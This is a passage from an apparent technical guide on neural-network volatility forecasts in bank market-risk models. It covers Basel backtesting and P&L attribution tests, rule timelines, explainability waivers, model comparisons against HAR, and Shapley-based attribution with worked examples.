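A forecast of tomorrow's volatility has little effect on the result of this formula. Suppose the network raises its forecast from 16% to 29% and the bank rescales its recent returns to match. Both $\text{ES}_{F,C}$ and $\text{ES}_{R,C}$ rise by the same proportion, so their ratio and the capital figure stay the same. With several assets whose forecasts change by different proportions, the two increases cancel only approximately. The forecast does not change the stressed figure either, because that figure comes from a fixed historical period in which every day has equal weight.

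The older rules base capital on the sum of a VaR for current conditions and a VaR for a stress period, both at 99% confidence over ten days. If a network's forecast feeds into the current VaR, a lower forecast soon lowers the capital requirement.

#### Backtesting

The backtest uses two versions of the bank's daily profit and loss. The actual version includes trades made during the day. The hypothetical version revalues the previous evening's positions at the new day's prices. The bank counts exceptions against each version and uses the higher count.

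The multiplier on the capital figure rises in steps with the bank-wide number of exceptions, from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red zone. A bank with ten exceptions therefore holds a third more capital on this part of the calculation than a bank with four. Each trading desk is also tested separately. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% within twelve months, it must use the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators. Only a very poor model would fail this test, because an accurate one would produce about 2.5 exceptions at 99% and 6.25 at 97.5%.

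A volatility network could affect these counts, because a forecast that reacts faster to a shock should produce fewer clusters of exceptions. But the Basel text requires the VaR for the desk-level test to use the latest twelve months of data with equal weights. Filtered historical simulation rescales each past return to today's forecast, and it is unclear whether this meets the requirement. A bank should settle this with its supervisor before it builds a network for the purpose.

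#### The profit-and-loss attribution test

The attribution test checks whether the bank's risk system values a desk's positions nearly the same way as the trading desk does. Risk systems often use simplified pricing and fewer risk factors because they have to revalue a portfolio under many scenarios. Each day the bank calculates the hypothetical profit and loss on the positions with the desk's pricing and the "risk-theoretical" profit and loss with the risk system's pricing. It then compares the two series over 250 trading days.

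One measure is the Spearman correlation. The bank ranks the days from worst to best in each series and correlates the ranks, so a high value means the same days tend to be bad in both series. The other is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A distance of 0.09 means that, at some level of profit or loss, the share of days below that level differs by nine percentage points between the series.

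| Test | Measure | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-wide backtest | Exceptions to one-day 99% VaR in 250 days | 0 to 4 | 5 to 9 | 10 or more |
| Attribution test, per desk | Spearman correlation | Above 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.80 | Below 0.70 |
| Attribution test, per desk | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.12 | Above 0.12 |

A desk is green if both measures are in the green zone, red if either is in the red zone, and amber otherwise. An amber desk can keep its internal model but incurs a capital surcharge. A red desk must use the standardised approach.

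The Basel attribution test compares two calculations of the profit or loss on a day that has already happened, and neither uses a volatility forecast. It is unrelated to feature attribution methods such as SHAP, which divide a forecast among a model's inputs. If the share index falls 2%, the pricing system of the desk with €100 million of the index shows a loss of €2 million, and so does the risk system if it includes the index as a risk factor. The loss is the same whether the previous evening's volatility forecast was 16% or 29%, although VaR would have been €2.3 million in the first case and €4.3 million in the second. The attribution results would therefore not change if the bank replaced the HAR model with an LSTM, or even with random numbers.

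The test can fail on a desk that holds options. If the risk system uses one implied volatility (the volatility that option prices reflect) for every option on the index, while traders use a different one for each strike price, the two series will diverge on days when those volatilities move by different amounts. The bank can fix this by improving its pricing or adding risk factors. A green result is therefore no evidence that a network's forecasts are sound or that a SHAP chart describes them correctly.

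### When the new tests apply

The EU has postponed its version of the new market-risk rules twice, first to 1 January 2026 (ECB frequently asked questions) and then to the beginning of 2027 (ECB press release). In February 2026, Cornaglia still gave 2027 as the date. Because of the delays, the ECB's guide has one market-risk chapter for models under the older rules and another for models under the new ones. Some banks have already applied for permission under the new rules while still calculating capital under the old ones.

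In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority set 1 January 2027 as the start date for most of its Basel package but delayed the new internal-model rules for market risk until 1 January 2028. Banks with existing permissions can keep their older models until then. The US agencies proposed their version in July 2023 with a start date of July 2025, but that date passed without a final rule. Large US trading banks remain under the VaR-based rules until a final rule takes effect.

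A volatility network that feeds VaR under the older rules affects a bank's capital requirement now, but it will lose most of that influence when the new rules take effect. A bank that starts today may get permission too late to benefit, particularly in the EU.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which do not include models for market-risk capital. Recital 58, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, states that systems used "to calculate credit institutions' and insurance undertakings' capital requirements" should not count as high-risk. The ECB reads the Act the same way in its March 2026 opinion.

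The Act treats systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, while EU banking law expects a bank to use its internal credit model when it approves loans. Two authorities may therefore examine closely linked credit models and, the ECB warns, give conflicting guidance. This overlap does not arise for a model that forecasts the volatility of a share index, because the model does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. A network that a bank uses only for trading limits is also outside the high-risk category, since recital 58 does not mention that purpose. For market risk, the demand for explanations therefore comes from banking supervision.

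### Whether safeguards could replace a full explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that strict explainability rules could exclude better models. They note that complex models already attract closer scrutiny, so explainability matters most for the models that lack it. A bank that can't use a network to calculate capital also has less reason to develop one for managing risk, even if the network would measure risk more accurately.

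They suggest that a supervisor could first make developers justify a complex model against simpler challengers in a range of very different scenarios, which is close to what the ECB already expects. The supervisor could then waive part of the explainability standard for a model that performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The waiver would be available only if the gap in explainability was limited, and the supervisor would have to weigh how risky the model's use was.

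In return, the bank would frequently test whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, in some cases with outside testers, and monitor them continuously. Circuit breakers would stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. For uses that could threaten the bank's soundness, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as a relevant flaw appeared.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about regulatory capital. They suggest that supervisors might allow complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or apply a stricter output floor. Under Basel III, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the standardised figure once the floor is fully in force. If the standardised approach gives a requirement of €100 million for one portfolio and a network-based model gives €60 million, a 72.5% floor on that portfolio alone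 would raise the model's figure to €72.5 million, and a 90% floor would raise it to €90 million. With the 90% floor, the bank would still benefit from the model, but an error in the network could put the requirement no more than 10% below the standardised figure.

#### The case against waivers

The argument for waivers assumes that complex models perform better, so there is nothing to gain from a waiver where they are no more accurate than interpretable ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge a dissenting view, from the Global Risk Institute and Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, that complex models are not always more accurate.

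Superior performance is also hardest to prove for large losses, which matter most for capital, because they are rare. If losses exceed a model's VaR on 2% of days instead of 1%, the model still has about a 44% chance of producing four or fewer exceptions over 250 days and staying in the green zone. A network can have clearly lower average errors than HAR, but these mostly reflect ordinary days, and its crisis record may cover only one or two episodes. An explanation can help validators find problems without waiting for more crises. For example, a validator can object if the global curves show that the forecast stops rising once volatility passes 40%.

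The condition that the explainability gap be "limited" is also hard to apply, because there is no accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct and so no agreed way to measure the gap. A supervisor would have to grant or refuse waivers on judgement, under pressure from banks that would hold less capital if they got one.

Circuit breakers are particularly unsuitable for a volatility model because the bank needs the forecast most in extreme conditions. Suppose that in a crash the network forecasts 22% and HAR forecasts 40%, and the gap trips the breaker, which switches the bank to HAR. VaR on the €100 million position jumps from €3.2 million to €5.9 million. If several banks have similar networks and breakers, they may all have to sell at once. The breaker also needs a fallback model that is reliable in a crisis, and a bank that has one will find it hard to explain why it needs the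 network for capital on calmer days.

An output floor is the most convincing of the proposed safeguards because it limits the damage from a faulty model without requiring anyone to understand the model. But it does this by removing most of the capital saving, and therefore most of the incentive the waiver was meant to preserve.

The case against waivers is stronger for volatility networks, at least when they are used for capital. Under the new Basel formula, a forecast of tomorrow's volatility has little effect on the requirement, so a supervisor would be relaxing its standards for a small gain in accuracy. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests a better arrangement, in which firms could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune simpler models. The bank would then use HAR's forecast as the official figure, and the risk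 manager would investigate when the network's forecast was far from it.

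## Deciding whether a neural network is needed

A bank should decide whether it needs a neural network before it considers how to explain one. A network that forecasts no better than the HAR model adds validation work without any benefit. The ECB also expects a bank to justify a capital model's complexity by the model's performance. Published estimates of how much accuracy networks add vary, partly because researchers test them against different benchmark models, with different inputs and in different markets.

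### How to run the comparison

Every model should forecast the same quantity from the same data. If the network receives the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by S&P 500 option prices, HAR should receive it too. Otherwise the test cannot show whether a better forecast comes from the network or from the VIX.

The forecasts must be out of sample. The tester fits each model on data up to some date, forecasts the days that follow, then moves the date forward and repeats. Anything else estimated from data, such as input scaling or the choice of settings, must also use only data up to that date. Longer horizons need particular care. When the bank refits a 22-day forecasting model on 30 June, it can't train on a forecast date in mid-June, because the outcome is still unknown.

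#### A loss function for volatility

The usual score for a volatility forecast is QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood. For one day, with realised variance $RV_t$ and forecast $\widehat{RV}_t$, it is

$$\text{QLIKE}_t=\frac{RV_t}{\widehat{RV}_t}-\log\frac{RV_t}{\widehat{RV}_t}-1$$

A perfect forecast scores zero. *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility* (2025) uses a shorter form, $\log\widehat{RV}_t+RV_t/\widehat{RV}_t$, which ranks models in the same order. But percentage differences in the shorter form mean little because its level depends on the units of $RV_t$.

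QLIKE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high. This suits a risk manager, since low forecasts lead to losses beyond VaR. On the day when HAR forecasts 23.6% and the network 29%, both would miss by 2.7 points if realised volatility were 26.3%. Their squared errors would be equal, but HAR's QLIKE would be 0.025 and the network's 0.018. QLIKE also depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so a 10% miss is penalised equally at any level of volatility. Under squared error, a 10% miss at a volatility of 60% counts 14 times as much as one at 16%, so a few crisis days can decide the comparison.

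The choice of error measure can change which model ranks best. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compares nine pretrained models, including two versions of Chronos's successor, with eight econometric ones on 50 assets. Several pretrained models beat Log-HAR, a HAR model in logarithms, on squared error but not on QLIKE, because their forecasts were lower. Only the smallest, Tiny Time Mixers, had a lower average QLIKE than Log-HAR at every horizon, by 1.6% at one day. That advantage disappeared at the daily and weekly horizons once Brini adjusted the level of every model's forecasts. A bank should try the same adjustment, since a simple correction to HAR may produce all of the improvement.

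#### Significance and market conditions

The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether a difference in average loss could be chance. The tester subtracts the network's loss from HAR's each day and divides the average difference $\bar d$ by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\text{se}(\bar d)}$$

A test statistic above 1.96 favours the network at the 5% level. Suppose the average difference over 2,500 days is 0.005 and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the days were independent, the standard error would be 0.002 and the statistic 2.5. But forecast errors cluster, and if clustering doubles the standard error, the statistic falls to 1.25 and is no longer significant. A network with no real advantage also exceeds 1.96 by chance about 2.5% of the time, so a bank that tries forty such networks should expect about one to pass. The Model Confidence Set accounts for these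 multiple comparisons by discarding the worst models until the data can no longer distinguish between those that remain.

Finally, the tester should report calm and crisis periods separately, because calm days dominate an overall average.

### Networks against HAR on the S&P 500

Kılıç applied this kind of design to the S&P 500, in a paper revised in August 2026. The data cover 1996 to 2025, and the forecasts, which start in 2006, are for one, five and 22 trading days ahead. The ten models include HAR, three versions of HAR whose coefficients change with market conditions, and ARFIMA, in which the influence of past days fades by a power law. The machine-learning models are XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, a simple feedforward network, an LSTM and two other recurrent networks. Kılıç refitted all ten models once a year, using either all earlier data or the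 latest ten years.

The table gives selected results for ten-year windows. Squared errors are in (percent per day)², and Kılıç computes the shorter form of QLIKE, using volatility rather than variance.

| Model | Squared error, 1 day | QLIKE, 1 day | Squared error, 22 days | Squared error, 1 day, COVID shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.093 | 0.586 | 0.240 | 0.865 |
| Threshold HAR | 0.092 | 0.580 | 0.255 | 0.776 |
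| Markov-switching HAR | 0.052 | 0.570 | 0.154 | 0.343 |
| ARFIMA | 0.103 | 0.590 | 0.104 | 1.002 |
| XGBoost | 0.118 | 0.584 | 0.270 | 1.632 |
| Feedforward network | 0.093 | 0.581 | 0.275 | 0.846 |
| LSTM | 0.109 | 0.582 | 0.282 | 1.475 |

At the one-day horizon, the LSTM has a slightly better QLIKE than HAR but a 17% higher squared error. This suggests that it does well on ordinary days and badly on a few extreme ones, and the results for separate periods support this. Its squared error was 10% below HAR's between mid-2021 and 2024, but 40% above it in the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and 71% above it in the COVID shock of February to April 2020.

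One likely reason is that the ten-year window for 2020 no longer contained the 2008 crash. When Kılıç trained on all data since 1996 and added more inputs, the LSTM was the best one-day model of the COVID shock. Another possible reason is that the LSTM's design can limit how high its forecasts go, while HAR has no ceiling. Each entry of the LSTM's summary $h_t$ lies between −1 and 1, so if the final layer is linear, the forecast cannot exceed that layer's intercept plus the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A validator can calculate this ceiling in a minute and compare it with the volatility of past crashes.

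The extra inputs included the VIX, interest rates, news sentiment and measures of economic and geopolitical uncertainty. Elastic Net, a penalised regression, selected among them. Every model also kept its own volatility inputs, the three HAR averages for all models except ARFIMA. With ten-year windows, the feedforward network's one-day squared error fell to 0.082, against 0.086 for HAR, but its QLIKE was worse, at 0.586 against 0.583. Results for 40 individual US stocks were even less favourable. With five-year windows, the best machine-learning model beat HAR on one-day QLIKE for only 5% of the stocks and did significantly worse for 55%.

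Poor training does not seem to explain these results. Neither refitting every quarter nor averaging over 40 random starting points instead of three changed the ranking much. The differences also matter little for VaR. With ten-year windows, losses exceeded the one-day 99% VaR on 1.48% of days under HAR and 1.42% under the LSTM, a difference of about one exception in seven years.

#### Two results that need checking

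Econometric models achieve the largest gains in the table, and the size of those gains is surprising. Markov-switching HAR cuts HAR's one-day squared error by 44%, although it only lets the intercept and the daily coefficient take two values each. The model weights its two equations by the probability that the market is calm or turbulent, and Kılıç states that these probabilities use only information available on the forecast date. A bank that finds a similar gain should check that this is also true of its own code, because a standard filter infers the state on a given day from how well each equation fits that day's outcome, which is unknown when the forecast is made.

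In Kılıç's study, ARFIMA's squared error is about 0.104 at one, five and 22 days, although forecasts normally get worse with distance. In the COVID shock, its 22-day error of 0.783 was even lower than its one-day error. The longer forecasts may have used data that would not yet have been available. Brini tested ARFIMA on the same 40 stocks, among other assets, and found that a simple average of Log-HAR and Tiny Time Mixers matches the best single model at each horizon. That makes it unlikely that ARFIMA halves HAR's error, as Kılıç reports for the typical stock at 22 days. Kılıç's comparison of HAR with the networks is more reliable because it does not depend on these ARFIMA results.

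### A study in which networks won

Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, reported results more favourable to neural networks. They forecast the realised variance of 29 large US stocks with data from 2001 to 2017, using feedforward networks with at most 30 hidden units. Given only the three HAR averages, their best network had a squared error 4.6% lower than HAR's at the one-day horizon. With nine more inputs, including each stock's implied volatility and a marker for earnings announcements, the reduction was 11.5%.

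Most of that larger gain did not require a network. With the same extra inputs, Log-HAR's error was 9.9% below HAR's, within two percentage points of the network's improvement. In a direct comparison, the network's squared error was only 1.7% lower than Log-HAR's. The case for machine learning was stronger at one month, where the same network beat Log-HAR by 9% and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, beat Log-HAR by 31%. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to past volatility fading more slowly in the machine-learning forecasts.

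They also measured how much each input mattered. Their measure starts from accumulated local effects, a curve showing how the average forecast changes as one input rises. They take the standard deviation of each curve over the training data and divide it by the total for all inputs:

$$VI_j=\frac{I_j}{\sum_k I_k}$$

For a linear model the curve is a straight line, so $I_j$ is the coefficient times the standard deviation of the input. Take example HAR coefficients of 0.4 for the latest day, 0.3 for the week and 0.2 for the month. The average standard deviations of these inputs in their data are 12.3, 11.5 and 10.9 points, so the day accounts for 47% of the total importance, the week 33% and the month 21%.

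All the models examined relied mainly on the latest day's volatility, the weekly average and implied volatility. The network and the random forest gave implied volatility more weight than the linear models did, so it is worth trying as an input to HAR before committing to a network. Earnings announcements scored low, but the importance measure averages over all days and so understates inputs that matter a great deal on only a few.

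#### Why the results differ

Kılıç's test period includes both 2008 and 2020, while Christensen and colleagues tested on the last fifth of their sample, roughly mid-2014 to 2017, which contains no long crisis. Even in that period, the machine-learning advantage shrank to about 7% in the most volatile tenth of days. The difference in test periods does not fully explain the difference in results, since Christensen and colleagues report broadly similar results with shorter training samples that moved the financial crisis into the test period.

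The longer forecasts also had different targets. Christensen and colleagues forecast average variance over the coming month, while Kılıç forecasts volatility on a single day 22 days ahead. An average is smoother, and a model can forecast it well by correctly estimating how long a shock will last. The inputs differed too, and a stock's own implied volatility reflects news about that company that market-wide indicators miss.

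The review by Gunnarsson and colleagues is more encouraging for LSTMs, but also finds that econometric models commonly perform about as well. Most of the studies it covers used outside data, so readers need to check whether each study's econometric benchmark had the same data.

For a one-day forecast of a share index, a neural network will probably beat a good interpretable model by a few percent at most, with a real risk of doing worse in a crash. A network is more likely to help with forecasts of single stocks or monthly averages, or when the inputs are rich.

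### Interpretable alternatives

A network should be compared with log-HAR as well as HAR, because it may beat HAR merely by capturing a simple non-linearity. Log-HAR captures one too and is almost as easy to interpret as HAR. If its daily coefficient is 0.4, 10% higher volatility on the latest day raises the forecast by about 4%, plus a small extra effect through the weekly and monthly averages.

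Threshold HAR switches between two linear equations when an observed quantity crosses a set level. In Kılıç's version only the intercept and the daily coefficient change:

$$y_{t+h}=\begin{cases}\alpha_1+\beta_{1}\,y_t+\beta_5\,\bar y_t^{(5)}+\beta_{22}\,\bar y_t^{(22)}+\varepsilon_{t+h}, & z_t\le c\\ \alpha_2+\gamma_1\,y_t+\beta_5\,\bar y_t^{(5)}+\beta_{22}\,\bar y_t^{(22)}+\varepsilon_{t+h}, & z_t>c\end{cases}$$

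Here $z_t$ is a measure of recent changes in realised variance, and $c$ is the threshold. Suppose the second equation applies whenever variance has more than doubled in a day, with an intercept of −1.0 and a daily coefficient of 0.6. On the example day, volatility has risen from 20% to 30%, so variance is 2.25 times as high. The forecast is −1.0 + 18.0 + 6.6 + 3.4 = 27.0%, against 23.6% for HAR and 29% for the network. A risk manager can tell the trader that the extra 3.4 points over HAR come from one rule. But near the threshold, a tiny difference in the data moves the forecast by about three points. A smooth-transition version blends the equations gradually instead.

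In the table above, threshold HAR performs well one day ahead. Its QLIKE is slightly better than the LSTM's, and its squared error in the COVID shock is about half as large. It has no such advantage 22 days ahead, where it does worse than plain HAR.

Markov-switching HAR is a little harder to interpret. If the probability of the turbulent state is 70%, and the equations for the turbulent and calm states give 27.0% and 23.6%, the forecast is their weighted average, 26.0%. That average is easy to check, but the 70% depends on the whole history of the series.

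An additive model replaces each straight line in HAR with a curve:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\alpha+f_1(y_t)+f_5(\bar y_t^{(5)})+f_{22}(\bar y_t^{(22)})$$

The three curves make up the complete model, and the bank can print them on one page. A small neural network can learn each curve, which gives the model some of a network's flexibility while leaving every curve open to inspection. However, the effect of the daily input cannot depend on the weekly input unless the bank adds a term for that pair.

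A constrained network still has many parameters, but it must satisfy a rule that the bank chooses. For example, if all the weights in a feedforward network are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, higher past volatility can never lower the forecast. This constraint rules out one kind of absurd behaviour in conditions absent from the data. It does not explain the size of any forecast, and it still allows the forecast to level off in a crash. Neither Kılıç nor Christensen and colleagues tested additive models or constrained networks of this kind, so a bank would have to include them in its own comparison.

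### The argument for using only interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a model, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be identical to it. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

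Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate. When the inputs are structured and meaningful, simple models often perform as well as complex ones after careful work on the data. Rudin therefore suggests a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how well interpretable models performed.

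Volatility forecasting fits this description well. HAR's inputs are three averages that traders understand, and the results above show that a network adds little at short horizons. Rudin's main examples are decisions about people, such as bail, where errors may never be discovered. A volatility forecast is easier to check because the outcome is known the next day.

The counterargument is that a large, proven gain in accuracy can justify some loss of clarity. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. They had good evidence that it did work, and refusing it would have harmed patients. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to banks when they suggest relaxing explainability standards for clearly superior models. If a network halved forecast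 errors in a crash, a bank that rejected it for being opaque would be choosing a less accurate measure of its risk.

The two sides disagree mainly about how often such gains exist and what would prove them, and less about principle. Because severe crises are rare, the reply is weakest for market-wide crashes, where the benefit would be greatest. Rudin's rule is the better default for volatility models, and the network's developer should have to show why a particular case is an exception.

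### A decision rule for validators

A validator can turn this into a test with conditions fixed before anyone sees the results. The network should have to meet all five:

1. It beats the best interpretable rival, not just HAR. The rivals include Log-HAR, threshold HAR and an additive model, with the same inputs and refitting dates.
2. Its average QLIKE, in the form that is zero for a perfect forecast, is at least 5% lower, and the gain is larger than the variation between retrained copies of the network. The 5% is a judgement, and a bank could set it higher for a capital model.
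3. The gain is statistically significant after allowing for every network the developers tried, and it survives a correction to the level of all the forecasts.
4. The network does no worse than the rival in each crisis period taken separately, including at least one that its training data did not contain.
5. The gain changes a figure that someone uses. On a €100 million index position, 0.2 points of annual volatility change the one-day 99% VaR by only about €29,000.

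If the network fails any condition, the interpretable model should supply the official forecast, and the bank can still run the network alongside it as a challenger. In the earlier example, the network's forecasts missed realised volatility by 2.8 points on average, and HAR's missed by 3.0. If threshold HAR misses by 2.85 points, the network reduces the error by less than 2%, and the bank should use threshold HAR.

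## Explaining one volatility forecast, step by step

To explain why a network's forecast is high today, a risk manager has to choose an output, a set of inputs, a baseline and a method. Each choice can change the explanation, so the bank should record all four with it.

A small known formula can stand in for the network, because readers can then check each step by hand. Let $D$, $W$ and $M$ be the daily, weekly and monthly average volatilities in percent. The forecast is

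$$f(D,W,M)=2+0.4D+0.35W+0.15M+0.02\,\max(D-15,0)\,\max(W-15,0)$$

The first four terms form a HAR model. The last term makes a turbulent day count for more when the week has also been turbulent, and it is zero unless both $D$ and $W$ exceed 15. If $D$ is 40, $W$ is 25 and $M$ is 18 today, the HAR terms give 29.45 and the last term adds 5, so the forecast is 34.45%. In a calm market with all three inputs at 15, the forecast would be 15.5%.

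The explanation has to divide the difference of 18.95 points among the inputs. In a linear model, each input's share would be its coefficient times its change. Here the last term depends on $D$ and $W$ jointly, so raising $D$ from 15 to 40 adds 10 points if $W$ is still 15, but 15 points if $W$ is already 25. The Shapley value averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. $D$ changes before $W$ in half of the orders, so its attribution is 12.5. The attributions for $W$ and $M$ are 6.0 and 0.45, and the three add up to 18.95. Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and SHAP applies it to a model's inputs.

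### Choosing the output

A network may forecast volatility, variance or the logarithm of either, and the analyst can explain any of them. The table gives the Shapley attributions in three forms for the same forecast and calm baseline.

| Output | $D$ | $W$ | $M$ | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility, in percentage points | +12.5 | +6.0 | +0.45 | +18.95 |
| Variance, in percent squared | +609 | +316 | +22 | +947 |
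| Logarithm of volatility, as a factor | ×1.707 | ×1.275 | ×1.021 | ×2.223 |

The daily input accounts for 66% of the rise in volatility, 64% of the rise in variance and 67% of the rise in the logarithm. These shares are close, but each output needs its own calculation because the analyst can't convert one row into another. For example, squaring 12.5 gives 156, not 609.

Changing the output can also create or remove interactions between inputs. A HAR forecast of volatility is a weighted sum of its inputs, but squaring it introduces products of those inputs. For Log-HAR, the logarithm of the forecast splits exactly into one term per coefficient. A trader who sees volatility in percent should get an explanation in percentage points. A validator checking a network trained on logarithms may prefer multiplicative factors.

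Some software explains an intermediate value instead of the final forecast. *Realised Volatility Forecasting* (2021), which forecasts volatility from financial text, explains the output layer's "pre-activation", the value before the network's final transformation. Such attributions add up to that value, so they are not in percentage points of volatility if the transformation is non-linear.

A network that forecasts several horizons needs a separate explanation for each horizon. A forecast averaged over several networks, such as Kılıç's, is simpler to explain because its Shapley attributions are the averages of the individual networks' attributions, provided that all the networks use the same baseline.

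### Choosing the inputs and grouping the lags

Developers usually transform the data before a network receives them, so a standard tool explains the forecast in terms of the transformed inputs. Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon (2026), in *Shapley-Based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models*, studied networks that infer the parameters of an option-pricing model from a grid of implied volatilities. Their preprocessing removes correlations by blending the volatilities of many options into each input, so they warn against interpreting their charts option by option. A bank can avoid this problem by treating the preprocessing as part of the model and attributing the forecast to the raw volatilities.

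Overlapping inputs cause a different problem. In the worked example, the latest day is also one-fifth of $W$ and one twenty-second of $M$. The analyst could instead use three separate groups of days as inputs: the latest day, the four days before it, which average 21.25%, and the 17 days before those, which average about 15.9%. With a baseline of 15% for every day, the latest day gets 15.67 points, the four days before it 3.17 and the rest of the month 0.11. The forecast and the baseline are unchanged, but the latest day's share now includes its effect on the weekly and monthly averages. A trader who asks how much a single volatile day matters needs these figures.

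#### Why lags need grouping

An exact Shapley calculation covers every combination of inputs. A network that takes 22 days of four variables has 88 inputs and therefore about $3\times10^{26}$ combinations. Grouping each variable's 22 days into the latest day, the rest of the week and the rest of the month reduces this to 12 groups and 4,096 combinations.

One option is to group all the lags of a variable together. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) describes one such method, Vector SHAP. Researchers have applied it to realised-volatility forecasts for Korea's KOSPI index, where it was faster than standard SHAP. It can show whether implied volatility mattered more than interest rates, but not whether yesterday's values mattered more than last week's.

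WindowSHAP groups neighbouring time steps instead. Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, in *WindowSHAP*, divide each variable's history into windows and treat each window as one player in the Shapley calculation. If $\Omega$ is the set of all windows and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the windows in $S$ have their actual values, the attribution of window $\omega$ is

$$\phi_\omega=\sum_{S\subseteq\Omega\setminus\{\omega\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|\Omega|-|S|-1)!}{|\Omega|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{\omega\})-v(S)\big]$$

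The method has three versions:

- Stationary WindowSHAP uses windows of equal length.
- Sliding WindowSHAP compares one window with the rest of the history, moves the window along and repeats. A time step's attribution is an average over the windows that contain it.
- Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with the whole history as one window. It halves any window whose attribution exceeds a threshold, and stops when none does or when it reaches a maximum number of windows.

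Nayebi and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks that read hospital data. With 62 variables and 120 hourly steps, a standard SHAP calculation took about 104 seconds and 90 gigabytes of memory. Merging every ten steps cut the processing time by 80%. They also note that no single threshold suits every case in the dynamic version. In a volatility forecast, for example, the attributions might add up to one point on a calm day and 19 points in a crisis. A threshold of half a point would leave most windows whole on the calm day but split many in the crisis.

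TimeSHAP, an earlier method, merges the oldest time steps once their combined importance falls below a tolerance. Nayebi and colleagues object that the oldest steps are not always the least important. Assuming that they are is more reasonable for volatility, where the influence of past days usually fades, but merging those days would hide a network's reliance on an old shock.

The evidence on where to cut a series into segments comes mostly from other fields. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of cutting series on five data sets, including hand gestures and starlight. The number of segments mattered more than the cutting method, and equal lengths usually did at least as well as more elaborate methods. For volatility, unequal windows that follow the HAR model are still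 the better starting point, because five-day windows would merge the latest day with the four before it, and traders most want to tell those days apart.

Both WindowSHAP and Papadeas and colleagues divide a window's attribution equally when they need a figure for each time step:

$$\phi_t=\frac{\phi_\omega}{|\omega|}$$

This keeps the total correct but adds no information. In the worked example, each of the four earlier days would get 0.79 points, even if one of them had a volatility of 30% and the others about 18%. A validator who needs a separate attribution for each day can use a method such as *TempShap* (2026), which attributes the forecast to each pair of variable and lag. In a test with eight variables and 24 lags, it located two artificial signals to within one lag.

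### Choosing the baseline

Every attribution compares a forecast with a baseline, so the choice of baseline should depend on the question being asked. The table shows attributions for the same 34.45% forecast against three baselines.

| Question | Baseline $D$, $W$, $M$ | Baseline forecast | $D$ | $W$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the forecast above its calm level? | 15, 15, 15 | 15.5% | +12.5 | +6.0 | +0.45 |
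| Why has it risen since yesterday? | 22, 20, 17 | 21.05% | +9.9 | +3.35 | +0.15 |
| How does today differ from a sustained crisis? | 30, 30, 30 | 33.5% | +6.5 | −3.75 | −1.8 |

The weekly input's contribution changes sign in the last row because volatility of 25% is high compared with a calm period but low compared with a month-long crisis at 30%. One chart can therefore show $W$ pushing the forecast up while another shows it pushing the forecast down, and both can be correct. A reader who doesn't know the baseline could easily think the charts contradict each other.

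The last row also shows why percentages can mislead. Today's forecast is only 0.95 points above the crisis baseline, because the lower weekly and monthly figures offset most of the effect of the higher daily one. $D$ would account for 684% of that difference. The analyst should report points rather than percentages whenever attributions have opposite signs.

For a daily report to traders, yesterday's inputs are often the best baseline because traders mostly ask what has changed. Those inputs also occurred together on a real day, so the combination is possible. A validator who compares explanations over several months needs a fixed baseline, such as the median inputs of a stated calm period. The bank should choose this baseline before looking at the results, since a developer could otherwise pick one that makes an awkward input look unimportant.

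Advice on baselines from other fields transfers badly to volatility, which has no neutral state. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. With every input at zero, the example formula forecasts 2%, and the attributions are 18.5, 11.25 and 2.7 points. These figures compare today with a market in which prices never move, a comparison a bank is unlikely to need. Some software uses zero by default, so the analyst should check what zero represents. If the developers standardised each input by subtracting its average, zero represents a market with every input at its average.

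#### Using many baselines at once

SHAP software often compares the case with each case in a background sample and averages the results. Afzali and colleagues used a sample of 100 randomly chosen cases. Suppose the sample contains two days, one with all inputs at 15 and one with all inputs at 30. The average baseline forecast is 24.5%, and the attributions are the averages of the first and last rows of the table: 9.5 for $D$, 1.13 for $W$ and −0.68 for $M$. Averaging hides that $W$ raised the forecast by 6 points in one comparison and lowered it by 3.75 in the other.

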